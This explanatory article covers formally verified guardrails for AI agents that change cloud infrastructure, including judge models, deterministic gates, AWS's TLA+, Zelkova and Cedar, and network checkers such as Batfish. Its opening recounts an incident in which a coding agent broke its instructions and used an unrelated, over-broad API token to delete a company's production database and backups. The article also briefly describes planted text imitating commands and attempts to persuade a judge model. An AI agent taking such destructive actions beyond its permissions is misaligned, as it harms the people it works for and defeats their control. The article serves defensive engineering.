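# Formally verified guardrails for infrastructure changes proposed by AI agents

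## What is a verified guardrail for an AI agent that changes infrastructure?

A guardrail for an AI agent is a component that inspects each action the agent proposes and can stop it before it takes effect. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions in other systems. *Infrastructure changes* are actions that alter servers, networks, databases, permissions or their configuration. A guardrail is *formally verified* if a machine-checked proof shows that some part of the system meets a precise written rule. Infrastructure suits formal verification better than most of what agents do, because cloud providers already represent it as structured data. A firewall rule, for example, is a few numbers, which a program can analyze exactly. A single wrong change to infrastructure can also do a great deal of damage.

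On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production (live) database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their reservations and payments. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a code editor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and that a separate company, Railway, hosted the database. Press accounts confused who supplied what. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, describes the agent as a product of the hosting company. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying things out, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. For that it needed an API token, a string that authorises whoever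 presents it, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. One call to Railway's `volumeDelete` function removed the data, and apparently the backups, in nine seconds.

Railway agrees with Crane about how the deletion happened but disputes the claim that it offered no way to limit a token. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious and that this token gave access to the whole account. At the time, a deletion made in Railway's dashboard became final only after 48 hours, while the same deletion sent through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to API deletions too. Railway, which keeps separate offsite copies, did restore the data,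 and its chief executive told Leib that the team recovered everything within 30 minutes of reaching Crane.

The agent had instructions against actions like this, including one that forbade destructive git commands (git is the standard tool for tracking versions of code) unless the user explicitly asked for them. Crane emphasized the "confession" the agent wrote afterwards, which listed the rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because a model will produce a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one. The git instruction is more informative because nothing enforced it and, read literally, it did not even cover deleting a storage volume, which has nothing to do with git.

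### From model output to a deleted database

A language model cannot delete anything by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result is added to the conversation. At PocketOS, the model requested a shell command, which sent a web request containing the token to Railway's API, and the API executed that request.

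The API belongs to the *control plane*, the interfaces and programs through which people and software create, alter and delete infrastructure. *Control planes and data planes*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, contrasts it with the data plane, which does a service's everyday work. Launching a server is a control-plane action, while the running server and the reads and writes to its disk belong to the data plane. Agents can now reach the control plane directly. In May 2026, AWS released a server that lets a coding agent use a single tool to call any AWS API, covering more than 15,000 operations (AWS, 2026). AWS notes that the tool uses the user's existing credentials. The agent can therefore delete anything the user can, unless someone has restricted it separately.

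A slower route, *infrastructure as code*, leaves more room for checking. Engineers write files that describe the infrastructure they want, and a tool works out how to get there. The best-known such tool is HashiCorp's Terraform. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the real objects, compares it with the files, and proposes changes that would make the two match. This list of changes is the *plan*, and producing it does not change the infrastructure. A person or a program can read it, reject it, or save it and have Terraform execute exactly that list later.

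A plan is close to ideal for checking an agent's work because it shows the whole change before any of it happens. People also seem to read plans more carefully than single requests. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, agents often skip the plan. AWS observes that coding agents asked to build infrastructure tend to use direct commands instead of its infrastructure-as-code tools, and that they write permissions far broader than the job needs.

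*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent and model full administrator rights over test systems and set them 12 tasks, mostly repairs, with three attempts at each. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair would last, for instance through a restart, and only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. A model that reviewed the logs afterwards flagged 27 of 16,511 commands as risky, about one in 600. That rate is low, but a single command was enough to cause the PocketOS incident.

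### Four kinds of restraint

People use the word "guardrail" for at least four different things, and only one of them is the subject here.

An instruction in the prompt is the weakest kind of guardrail. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing". Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, trace this weakness to the model's input, which combines its owner's instructions and any other text it reads, including text planted by an attacker, in one stream of tokens. If the model tells commands from data only by their content, data can be written to imitate a command. Training can make this rarer but, on Bhattarai and Vu's argument, cannot guarantee that it never happens.

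Many products now add a second model that judges each action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in detail. A fast filter passes or flags each action that simpler rules have not already allowed, and only the flagged actions get a slower, reasoned review. The judge sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the judge to allow an action. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its authority. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as consent.

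Human reviewers did much worse than a 17% miss rate in a later Anthropic study. Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session with 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the judging model blocked 89% of them. This is good evidence that a judging model beats a tired person clicking "approve", and that may be the comparison that matters for everyday coding. But the model still missed some commands, so it can't guarantee that a dangerous change will be blocked. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

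A hand-written check, such as a script that searches each command for forbidden words or a list of permitted commands, gives the same result every time, and no argument can change it. But it covers only what its author thought of. A filter for the delete command in Railway's command-line tool would have missed the PocketOS deletion, which was sent as a plain web request. Lists of permitted commands can also allow too much. Anthropic found that many users had given blanket permission to run Python programs, which in practice permits nearly anything.

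The remaining kind is a rule with formal semantics, enforced by a gate. A rule has formal semantics if its meaning is defined mathematically, so that every possible sequence of events either satisfies or violates it, regardless of which program does the checking. A hand-written script has no such separate definition, so if it allows a questionable change, people can only argue about what its author meant. With a formal rule, a machine can search for unwanted changes that the rule allows, or for contradictions between rules. Someone can also try to prove that the gate's program agrees with the rule on every input.

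Bhattarai and Vu describe how such a gate works. The model proposes an action from a fixed, finite vocabulary. A deterministic checker, which contains no language model, evaluates the action, its parameters and the context, and returns allow or deny. If the action is allowed, a trusted adapter turns the proposal into a real API call, so the model never writes the call itself. They state a theorem that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, no sequence of model outputs can cause a denied action. The guarantee depends heavily on those two conditions. It also doesn't make the model less erratic or prevent it from doing harm with actions the rules permit.

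Formal rules and judging models are not always clearly separate, because a formal rule may depend on a judgement. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) distinguishes conditions that a program can evaluate exactly, such as whether today's payments exceed a cap, from conditions that only a fallible judge can evaluate, such as whether an email contains personal data. In infrastructure, a program can evaluate exactly whether a port is open, but only a fallible judge can evaluate whether a database matters to the business. A rule that depends on a fallible judgement can give the wrong result when the judge is wrong, even if the rule's logic is precise.

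### What "verified" can refer to

Take a simple rule: no agent may delete a storage volume labelled "production". There are four things here that somebody might verify.

A guardrail that forbids deleting labelled volumes can be verified in several ways. A proof about the rule set might show that this rule and the others never contradict each other, or that no combination of permitted steps deletes a labelled volume. A proof about a proposed change shows that the plan deletes no labelled volume when applied to the state from which Terraform computed it. A proof about the gate's code shows that the program blocks whatever the rule forbids. A proof about the running system would show that labelled volumes survive, so it would have to account for the provider's software, engineers who log in manually, and every other route to the control plane.

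Proving any one of these does not prove the others. If someone forgot to label the volume, its data can be lost even though the rules are consistent, the plan passes, and the gate's code is correct. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that a system of agents always preserves its declared invariants (conditions that must hold at all times), whatever the agents propose. It puts badly specified invariants out of scope, and the system will enforce those too. The running system can also end up different from what the plan's preview showed, because, as HashiCorp warns, other changes made in the meantime can alter the plan's final effect.

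*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and also treats specification, verification and enforcement as separate stages, each of which can fail. It identifies specification as the bottleneck. On a single benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Newer models may well do better, but if a model writes the rule, a later proof may be correct and still concern the wrong rule.

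### Terms for rules and gates

A *trace* is the ordered record of actions and events in a run. For example, a trace might show that the agent opened port 22 on a web server, restarted the server, and then closed port 22. A *specification* is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the system must or must not do. To turn the rule "Port 22 is closed whenever the agent is not working on the server" into a specification, someone has to write it as a formula over traces and define "working on" in terms of particular events.

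The most important division among specifications comes from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*. A *safety property* is a rule whose every violation shows up at some definite point in a trace. "Nobody switches off the audit log" is one: if it fails, it fails at a particular moment, and nothing that happens later can mend it. Write σ for an infinite run and σᵢ for its first *i* steps. Then P is a safety property exactly when

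for every σ outside P, there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, the run σᵢβ is outside P.

A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, for example that every server the agent takes out of service eventually returns. No finite trace can break it. The server may have been down for three weeks, but it could still come back tomorrow. Formally, P is a liveness property when

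for every finite trace α, there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

Many useful rules are neither pure safety properties nor pure liveness properties. For example, "the old database keeps running until the new one takes over, and the new one does take over" has a safety part (the old database does not stop early) and a liveness part (the handover happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split into a safety property and a liveness property that must both hold.

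An *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula true and, if so, gives an example. The formula may involve numbers, strings and similar data. An engineer can use the solver to check whether any address outside the office network can reach the payroll server under the current firewall rules. The solver either returns such an address or proves that there is none, without trying the roughly four billion possible addresses one at a time.

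A *runtime monitor* reads a trace as it grows and reports whether the run still meets the specification. A monitor for the audit-log rule would raise an alarm as soon as someone switched the log off. A *gate* allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. For example, a gate might replace an immediate volume deletion with one that becomes final in 48 hours. In Ray's formal version, the gate bases its decision on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action, and whether the rule's conditions hold.

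A gate is *sound* if it never lets a violation of its rule through, whatever the agent proposes. It is *transparent* if it never blocks or alters behaviour that obeys the rule. A gate that guards the audit log by refusing every change to the logging settings is sound but not transparent, because it also refuses a harmless request to keep logs for longer. A gate that refuses only the command to switch the log off is transparent, but it is unsound if there is another way to switch the log off. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) observes that soundness alone is easy to achieve, because it puts no limit on how much a gate interferes. For example, a gate that blocks everything is sound. Achieving both is hard, and Ray proves that it is impossible for some rules.

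### The online shop

Suppose an online shop rents its computers from a cloud provider. Its website runs as three replicas, identical copies of the same program that share the traffic, so that customers notice nothing if one of them fails. Orders and customer records sit in a production database, and the developers have staging databases of their own. At three in the morning checkout starts failing, and an alert starts an agent, with no engineer awake. The agent can read logs, restart replicas, edit firewall rules, create and delete databases, and grant itself temporary permissions when a repair needs them. The shop's engineers want it to fix the fault under four rules:

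- R1: No database accepts connections from the internet.
- R2: No production database is deleted unless a backup was verified in the last 24 hours.
- R3: At least one of the service's three replicas is always healthy.
- R4: Every temporary permission is eventually revoked.

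## What have cloud companies already verified, and what did it cost?

Cloud companies were using formal methods years before AI agents began to change infrastructure. Amazon has published detailed accounts of using them to check the designs of databases and storage systems, the access policies that customers write, and the program that allows or denies each request to AWS. Amazon's own staff wrote most of these accounts, and companies are more likely to publish successful projects than abandoned ones.

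### Checking designs with TLA+ and P

In 2011, engineers at AWS began to describe designs in TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification defines every trace that a system can produce, so the engineer describes both normal operation and what happens when the network loses a message, a disk fails or an operator intervenes. A *model checker* then works through all the traces of a limited version of the system and, if it finds one that breaks a stated property, lists the steps.

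The first big success came with DynamoDB, a database Amazon launched in January 2012, which keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers. The engineer who created its replication mechanism had already tested it with simulated network failures, run it under heavy load for long periods, and written detailed informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* reports that the model checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, and the shortest trace that showed it had 35 steps.

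Another engineer tried TLA+ on an algorithm with a bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found it in seconds. It also found that the team's fix, which had already passed review, still failed on a different trace.

These were design mistakes. The code did what the engineers intended, but they had overlooked some rare combination of events. Such combinations do occur at the scale of Amazon's storage service S3, which was already handling 1.1 million requests per second in 2013.

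The same engineers report that formal specification did not help with one class of problem. If a server pauses for a moment, its clients may time out and try again, the extra requests slow the server further, and more clients time out. No step in this loop breaks a logical rule, and the system still makes some progress, but customers can't use it. TLA+ can express an upper limit on response time, but the disks and networks the system runs on don't guarantee one. An agent could cause this kind of failure while obeying all its rules. If the shop's agent restarts an overloaded replica, the other two take over its traffic and may slow down as well, but R3 still holds as long as one of them counts as healthy.

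The article also says "we do not know" whether the code implements the design that the model checker approved. Engineers usually ask about this when they hear about TLA+.

*Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that many engineers struggled with TLA+ once more teams tried it, apparently because it looks more like mathematics than like programming. The earlier article had reported that engineers at every level got useful results within two to three weeks. The first users of TLA+ were probably the keenest, which would explain the difference. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a system as a set of state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when they changed S3 so that a read always returns the latest write, and found several design bugs early by modeling the new protocol.

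In 2023 the P team built PObserve, a tool that checks a running system's logs against its P specification. It can reveal that the system has departed from its design, but only after it has happened. Amazon's teams also run systems inside a simulator that controls timing, failures and message order, so that a test can reproduce a rare ordering on demand. For the retry loops described above, they increasingly simulate how a whole system behaves under load. These simulations provide estimates, such as the likely spread of response times, but no guarantees.

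All of this protects Amazon's systems from their own bugs, but not from bad instructions from authorized callers. Even a perfectly designed database will delete its tables if someone with the right credentials tells it to, and the PocketOS agent had those credentials. The rules about who may do what need checking separately.

### Asking a solver what an access policy allows

An AWS access policy is a list of statements, each of which allows or denies the requests that meet its conditions. AWS grants a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. Let A₁ to Aₘ be the conditions of the allow statements and D₁ to Dₙ those of the deny statements. With ∨ for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", policy P grants request *r* exactly when this formula is true:

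P(r) = (A₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Aₘ(r)) ∧ ¬(D₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Dₙ(r))

Amazon's tool Zelkova translates policies into formulas of this kind. To check a policy, someone also has to describe the forbidden requests in a second formula, B(r), such as "the caller is outside the company". Zelkova then uses an SMT solver to check whether any request makes P(r) ∧ B(r) true, which would be a forbidden request that the policy allows.

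The same method can compare two policies. Suppose the online shop keeps its order backups in a storage area with this policy:

- Allow requests from the production network.
- Allow requests from the auditor's organization.
- Deny requests from the staging network.

While tidying up after a repair, the agent notices that neither allow statement mentions staging. The deny statement looks redundant, so the agent proposes to remove it. Write *n* for the network that a request comes from and *o* for the caller's organization:

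Old = (n = production ∨ o = auditor) ∧ ¬(n = staging)

New = (n = production ∨ o = auditor)

The solver searches for a request that makes New ∧ ¬Old true and returns *n* = staging, *o* = auditor. The second allow statement has no network condition, so it covers the auditor's staff on any network. Only the deny statement kept them from reading the backups through staging. If the agent instead rewrites the second statement as "allow requests from the auditor's organization, except from staging", it can safely drop the deny statement. The solver then proves that the old and new policies grant the same requests.

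A reviewer could spot the mistake in a three-line policy. Real policies can have many more statements, with wildcards and exceptions, and a reviewer can't check them one statement at a time because any deny statement may cancel part of any allow statement.

Amazon's use of this method grew in five years from about a thousand solver calls a day to a billion a day, mostly because Amazon stopped asking customers for specifications. At first, Zelkova needed a policy and a formal description of what was acceptable. Customers had to do a lot of work to write that description, and they got only a yes or no, with no sign of whether they had described the right thing. Amazon later built IAM Access Analyzer (IAM is AWS's system for managing identities and permissions), which needs only the policy and works out who has access.

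Access Analyzer does this by collecting the values that the policy mentions, which in the shop's case are production, staging and auditor, and using them to divide all possible requests into groups. It uses Zelkova to check the broadest groups first and splits a group only where it has to. The customer receives a short list of findings and decides whether each one is intended. Access from inside the customer's own account or organization counts as safe, so the findings cover only outsiders. The number of calls got so high because customers can switch the service on with one click, and it then repeats the analysis whenever a policy changes, and periodically even if none has.

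The findings leave out exceptions to keep them readable, so two different policies can produce the same findings. Both versions of the shop's policy, for example, would be summarized as allowing access to anyone on the production network and to anyone from the auditor's organization. This slightly overstates what the old policy allows, which is the safer direction for an error. But someone who read only the summary would miss the agent's change, which the direct comparison catches.

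The comparison also suits agents because the old policy can serve as the specification when no engineer is available overnight to judge a list of findings. A gate could pass any policy change that allows no request that the old policy denied, and hold the others until an engineer can review them. This assumes that the old policy was right, and it would block the agent whenever a repair needs a new permission.

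Solvers do not always finish in time, because wildcards such as `backup-*` make the problem extremely hard in the worst case. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. S3 relies on Zelkova to block public access to stored data. If every solver runs out of time, S3 has to treat the data as public and restricts access to it. This is sound, but it can block legitimate users who have changed nothing. Upgrading a solver can also cause this problem, so when a newer version of one solver was faster on many policies but slower on others, Amazon ran both versions.

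### Rebuilding the engine that applies the policies

Zelkova analyzes what a policy means, but a different program, the authorization engine, applies the policy to each request. If the engine has a bug, Zelkova's analysis of the policy can be correct and still not match what AWS allows. More than 200 AWS services call the engine, about a billion times per second in total. After it had been in use for about a decade, its maintainers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complex change was safe. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys et al.) describes how Amazon replaced it.

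The project took four years. The verification tools of the time handled the old Java engine's exceptions and mutable memory poorly, so the team decided to write a new engine in Dafny, a language in which programmers write the specification alongside the code. Dafny's verifier uses SMT solvers to check that the code meets the specification, and programmers have to add proof steps where the solvers cannot finish a proof.

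The team first wrote a simple, slow specification of what the old engine did, working from its code and documentation. They proved 52 properties of it, including that a matching deny statement always overrides an allow statement. They also compared an early version with the old engine on generated requests and found 13 differences.

They then wrote a fast implementation and proved that it gives the same answer as the specification on every input. The specification of wildcard matching, for example, is about ten lines long, but its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The fast version's running time grows only with the square of the length. It takes 220 lines, and half of them exist only for the proof. The team used a compiler they had built to turn the Dafny code into Java that the old engine's operators could read and review.

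The proof could not establish that the specification matched the old engine in every case that mattered to customers, so the team compared the engines on real traffic. Throughout 2023, the new engine ran in the background on production requests without affecting any decisions, first on 0.1% of the sample and eventually on all of it. This exposed seven mismatches, all caused by errors or omissions in the specification. One occurred because milliseconds mattered for some requests. The team had dropped them from dates to simplify the proofs, reasoning that changes take seconds to spread through a global cloud anyway. The eighth version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ production samples, and Amazon put it into service in early 2024. The old engine then ran in the background for another month without any disagreement before Amazon switched it off.

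The new engine is about three times as fast, and its average response time across services is 65% lower. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* gives a smaller gain, "50% faster", without explaining how Amazon measured it. The proof contributed to the speedup indirectly, by letting engineers try aggressive optimizations and find out immediately whether an optimization had changed any decision.

Because the specification describes the old engine, any rule there that was a bad idea is in the new engine too.

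### What Cedar leaves out, and why

Amazon could not simplify the AWS policy language because customers already depended on it. It could start from scratch with Cedar, an open-source authorization language it introduced in 2023. A Cedar policy permits or forbids an action on a resource and can include conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it.

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy language that has no general loops, cannot store or change data, and has no input or output. A decision depends only on the request, the policies, and the data the application supplies about its users and resources. Evaluation always ends, and the order of the policies does not affect the decision.

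These omissions make it possible to translate Cedar policies into formulas that a solver can always decide, at least in principle. The translation is exact, so the solver is correct whether it reports that two sets of policies are equivalent or returns a request on which they differ. General loops would make such a translation impossible, because a loop can run any number of times while a formula has a fixed length.

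In Cedar, a user can belong to a group that belongs to a larger group, but no group can contain itself. Without this rule, a solver may return an impossible counterexample in which group A is inside group B and group B is inside group A. Cedar's designers state the rule only for the finitely many users and groups that the policies refer to, because the solver may never finish if a formula covers every possible group. In their tests, translating and solving a comparison took 75 milliseconds on average.

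Rego, a widely used rival, is more expressive than Cedar, but it builds on Datalog, a logic language for which no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent.

Amazon now uses Cedar for rules about what agents may do. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) lists the mistakes that analysis catches before a policy takes effect, such as a `forbid` rule that forbids nothing.

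The price of this exactness is that Cedar has no memory. An engineer could write R2, the rule about backups, like this:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteDatabase", resource)
when { resource.environment == "production" }
unless { context.hoursSinceVerifiedBackup < 24 };
```

The policy only compares a number with 24. It cannot search the trace for a successful backup check, so another program has to calculate the number and send it with the request. If that program counts a half-finished backup as verified, Cedar will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number.

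A missing number is worse, because Cedar ignores any policy whose evaluation causes an error (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). If a request lacked `hoursSinceVerifiedBackup`, Cedar would therefore ignore the `forbid` above and allow the deletion if another policy permitted it. Cedar's validator rules out such errors, provided that every request has the form the engineer declared. A more cautious engineer could put the condition in the policy that permits deletion, so that an error would lead to a refusal.

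Cedar cannot enforce R4 because it acts only when someone makes a request. If the agent never revokes its temporary permission, there is no request to refuse.

The Cedar team verified less of their own code than the authorization engine's team did. They wrote a model of Cedar in a proof language and proved properties of it, but wrote the production code separately in the programming language Rust. *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (Hietala, 2023) describes the first version of the model, which was in Dafny. The team later rewrote it in Lean. Every day, a test system generates millions of policies and requests and checks that the model and the Rust code give the same answers.

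According to Disselkoen and colleagues, the proofs exposed four bugs and the testing 21 more. One of the four made the validator run forever on certain inputs, which random tests were very unlikely to hit. The testing found disagreements such as whether an IP address may contain octal numbers, but it missed a mistake in how the Rust code handled `in`, the operator that checks whether a user belongs to a group. That is a basic operation in access rules, and a proof about the Rust code itself would have had to cover it.

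### The cost, and how much of it AI removes

Checking a design takes fairly little engineering time. At Amazon, a single engineer could learn TLA+ and specify one algorithm within weeks, sometimes working in the evenings and at weekends. Engineers can also check later changes against the specification. AWS says a formal specification of S3's index let the team ship improvements every one to two months, instead of three or four times a year.

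Proving code correct takes far more work. Chakarov and colleagues don't say how many people worked on the authorization engine, but the paper has 38 authors, including Rustan Leino, who created Dafny. Few companies could assemble such a team. The team wrote about five lines of specification and proof for each line of implementation, compared with 20 for the first version of seL4, a well-known verified operating system kernel.

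The proofs also needed constant maintenance. An unrelated edit or a new version of a tool could make a solver fail on a proof it had previously accepted. At one stage, most changes broke at least one proof, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team made the proofs sturdier by spelling out more of the steps, which lengthened the proofs for the engine's text-processing code from 300 lines to 1,100.

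Brooker and Desai think the main obstacles to wider use of formal methods are the steep learning curve and the need for specialists. Universities rarely teach even basic formal reasoning, so new engineers usually haven't learned it.

AI should help a great deal with writing proofs. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, so nobody needs to trust the model that wrote it, and by 2026 AI systems can write long machine-checked proofs. Repairing a proof after an unrelated edit looks ideal for them, because the goal is fixed and the checker immediately shows whether the repair worked. For commercial software, however, Brooker and Desai only predict that language models will make formal methods easier to adopt, and they give no figures for the savings.

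The authorization engine gives a rough idea of how much effort AI-written proofs could save. The team spent a third of its effort on writing the specification, proofs and code, a third on compilation, and a third on testing. If AI had written every proof without the team's help, it would have saved at most a third of the total effort, and probably much less, since the proofs were only part of the first third. Today's models could also have written much of the compiler and the tests, so the total saving from AI might be far larger.

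AI seems less likely to remove the work of getting the specification right. The 13 early differences and the seven later mismatches all came from a specification that misdescribed the old engine, so better proofs would not have caught any of them. Amazon found them because it had a working engine to compare with and an enormous number of real requests. For R2, the shop's engineers have no such supply of requests and no older system that enforces the rule correctly, so they have to decide for themselves what counts as a verified backup.

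Models can also help write rules, and feedback from a solver improves their results. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model drafts Cedar policies and corrects them using the solver's counterexamples. In tests, the resulting policy was equivalent to the reference policy in 89% of 200 cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. An engineer who asks a model for a new rule usually has only a description in English, with no reference policy to compare the result with.

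## Can a proposed change be checked before it is applied?

Amazon's Zelkova can analyze an access policy from its text alone, but the effect of most other changes depends on the rest of the infrastructure. For those, a checker first has to work out what state the change would produce. It takes a record of the current servers, networks and databases, applies the proposed edits to a copy, and tests the result against each rule. The live system doesn't change during the check, so an agent can revise a bad proposal before it does any harm. The check is only as reliable as the record and the checker's model of how the real devices behave.

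### R1 as a formula

Under R1, no database may accept connections from the internet. Suppose the shop's company network uses two ranges of private addresses, 10.0.0.0 to 10.255.255.255 and 172.16.0.0 to 172.31.255.255. The production database listens on port 5432. Its firewall has a single rule, which admits connections from the website's replicas at 10.0.1.0 to 10.0.1.255. The firewall refuses all other connections.

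The agent finds that the cloud provider has restarted two replicas in another part of the network, where their addresses begin with 172.16.4. The replicas can't reach the database, so checkout fails for some customers. The agent proposes a second firewall rule that admits every address beginning with 172.

Write *s* for the address a connection comes from and *p* for the port it goes to. An address is really a 32-bit number, so ≤ has its usual meaning:

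Company(s) = (10.0.0.0 ≤ s ≤ 10.255.255.255) ∨ (172.16.0.0 ≤ s ≤ 172.31.255.255)

Existing(s, p) = (10.0.1.0 ≤ s ≤ 10.0.1.255) ∧ p = 5432

Proposed(s, p) = (172.0.0.0 ≤ s ≤ 172.255.255.255) ∧ p = 5432

The firewall admits a connection if either rule matches. To look for a violation of R1, the checker gives an SMT solver this formula:

(Existing(s, p) ∨ Proposed(s, p)) ∧ p = 5432 ∧ ¬Company(s)

The solver returns an example such as *s* = 172.32.0.1, *p* = 5432. The proposed rule admits this address because it begins with 172, but the address is just above the company's second range and belongs to somebody else on the public internet. The rule would open the database to nearly 16 million addresses outside the company. A reviewer could easily miss this, because many of the company's own addresses also begin with 172.

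Given the counterexample, the agent narrows its rule to the addresses it needs:

Corrected(s, p) = (172.16.4.0 ≤ s ≤ 172.16.4.255) ∧ p = 5432

With Corrected in place of Proposed, the solver reports that no values make the formula true. This is because Existing admits only addresses in the company's first range and Corrected admits only addresses in the second, so ¬Company(s) is false in both cases. The checker should also confirm that the two stranded replicas can now connect, since a firewall that blocks every address would also satisfy R1.

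This proof covers only one firewall, while R1 is about the database. If the database has no public address and no route from the internet, even the agent's first proposal would have exposed nothing. Missing a real exposure is the more dangerous error. Suppose a gateway elsewhere forwards connections from the internet to the database and replaces each source address with its own, 10.0.1.20. The connection then arrives at the firewall with a company address, and the firewall admits it. To establish R1 fully, a checker has to follow packets through every gateway, route and firewall on the way to the database.

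### Checking whole networks

Microsoft avoids much of that work by checking devices one at a time. Around 2012 its engineers realized that they could write access lists, the rules by which a network device admits or refuses traffic, as logical formulas. They built a tool called SecGuru, which, according to Microsoft, replaced manual reviews of proposed updates to these lists. *Validating datacenters at scale* (Padhye, Agrawal and colleagues, 2019) describes SecGuru and a second tool, RCDC, which checks forwarding tables (these determine where a device sends each packet). Both tools test each device against a local contract, a statement of what that device must do for the whole network to behave correctly. The checks can run in parallel and don't require a snapshot of the entire network. Microsoft derives the contracts automatically from the network's architecture, which removes much of the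 work of writing specifications.

For the shop, a local contract might say that every database firewall must refuse outside addresses, even if no route leads there from the internet. This is stricter than R1 and would block some harmless changes, but it would also protect the database if someone later added a route. *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* (Bjørner and Jayaraman, 2016) points out that a misconfiguration may go unnoticed until somebody attacks the network or a correctly configured device goes offline. Microsoft therefore checks the live network as well as proposed changes.

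Speed matters if a gate has to check every action. *VeriFlow* (Khurshid, Zou and colleagues, 2013) describes a checker that takes hundreds of microseconds each time a forwarding rule is added or removed. It sits between the network's central controller and its devices, and tests properties of the whole network, such as the absence of routing loops. Earlier tools worked offline and needed seconds to hours. The first design of *VeriFlow* reached this speed on an emulated network with recorded internet routing data, rather than a production network. Tools of this kind save time by grouping packets that the network treats identically and checking each group once. *Flash: Fast, Consistent Data Plane Verification for Large Scale Network Settings* reports that the number of groups could grow exponentially with the size of the network but is small in practice. It also reports that a later tool, APKeep,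 takes tens of microseconds per update.

These tools check forwarding tables, but an agent that edits a router's settings does not write those tables. Routers compute them by exchanging messages, so an edit to one router can change where traffic goes elsewhere in the network. Batfish, a tool used at many large companies, predicts the tables. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Batfish translates every device's configuration into a common format and simulates the routing protocols until the routes stop changing. It then builds a graph of the paths that packets can take from the resulting tables. To find out what can reach a database, it starts with all possible packets at the edge of the network and moves them along the graph, keeping at each link only the packets that the tables and firewalls let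 through. Batfish also models address translation, so it could find the path through the shop's gateway.

The first version of Batfish used the SMT solver Z3 to search for violations. Z3 was too slow on large networks, so the developers replaced it with binary decision diagrams, which are decision trees over the bits of a packet with duplicate branches merged. This made the search 12 times as fast on one test network. The developers also rewrote the routing simulation from Datalog into ordinary code, which made it about 1,500 times as fast.

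Brown and colleagues timed the current version of Batfish on 11 real networks. The largest has 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes. Batfish read its configuration, predicted its forwarding tables and answered 100 questions about who can reach what in about five minutes on a laptop. The network most like the shop's combines AWS with Cisco equipment and has 217 devices. Batfish needed less than five seconds to prepare it and a fraction of a millisecond for each question after that, which is fast enough for an agent to use during an outage.

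*A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, which introduced Batfish, reports many violations of three properties in the networks of two universities, and the operators confirmed most of them as errors. In a later case, an engineer planning to change how a network connected to its provider expected to edit only two devices. Batfish showed that routing policies on other devices interfered with the change, and after several rounds the engineer had edited ten. Users also run simpler checks for duplicate addresses or references to undefined policies. When one of these fails, it usually identifies the mistake directly, while a failed reachability check produces a packet that somebody then has to trace.

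Batfish also reports useless violations. An engineer may ask whether host A can always reach a service, and Batfish may report that it can't if A forges its source address. The result is correct but useless, because a switch drops such packets. Brown and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting each type of question to realistic packets. A gate can't dismiss a useless violation as an engineer would, so it might block a good repair. The engineers also found plain English surprisingly ambiguous. "Set A of hosts should reach set B" might mean that every host in A can reach every host in B, that at least one can reach at least one, or something in between.

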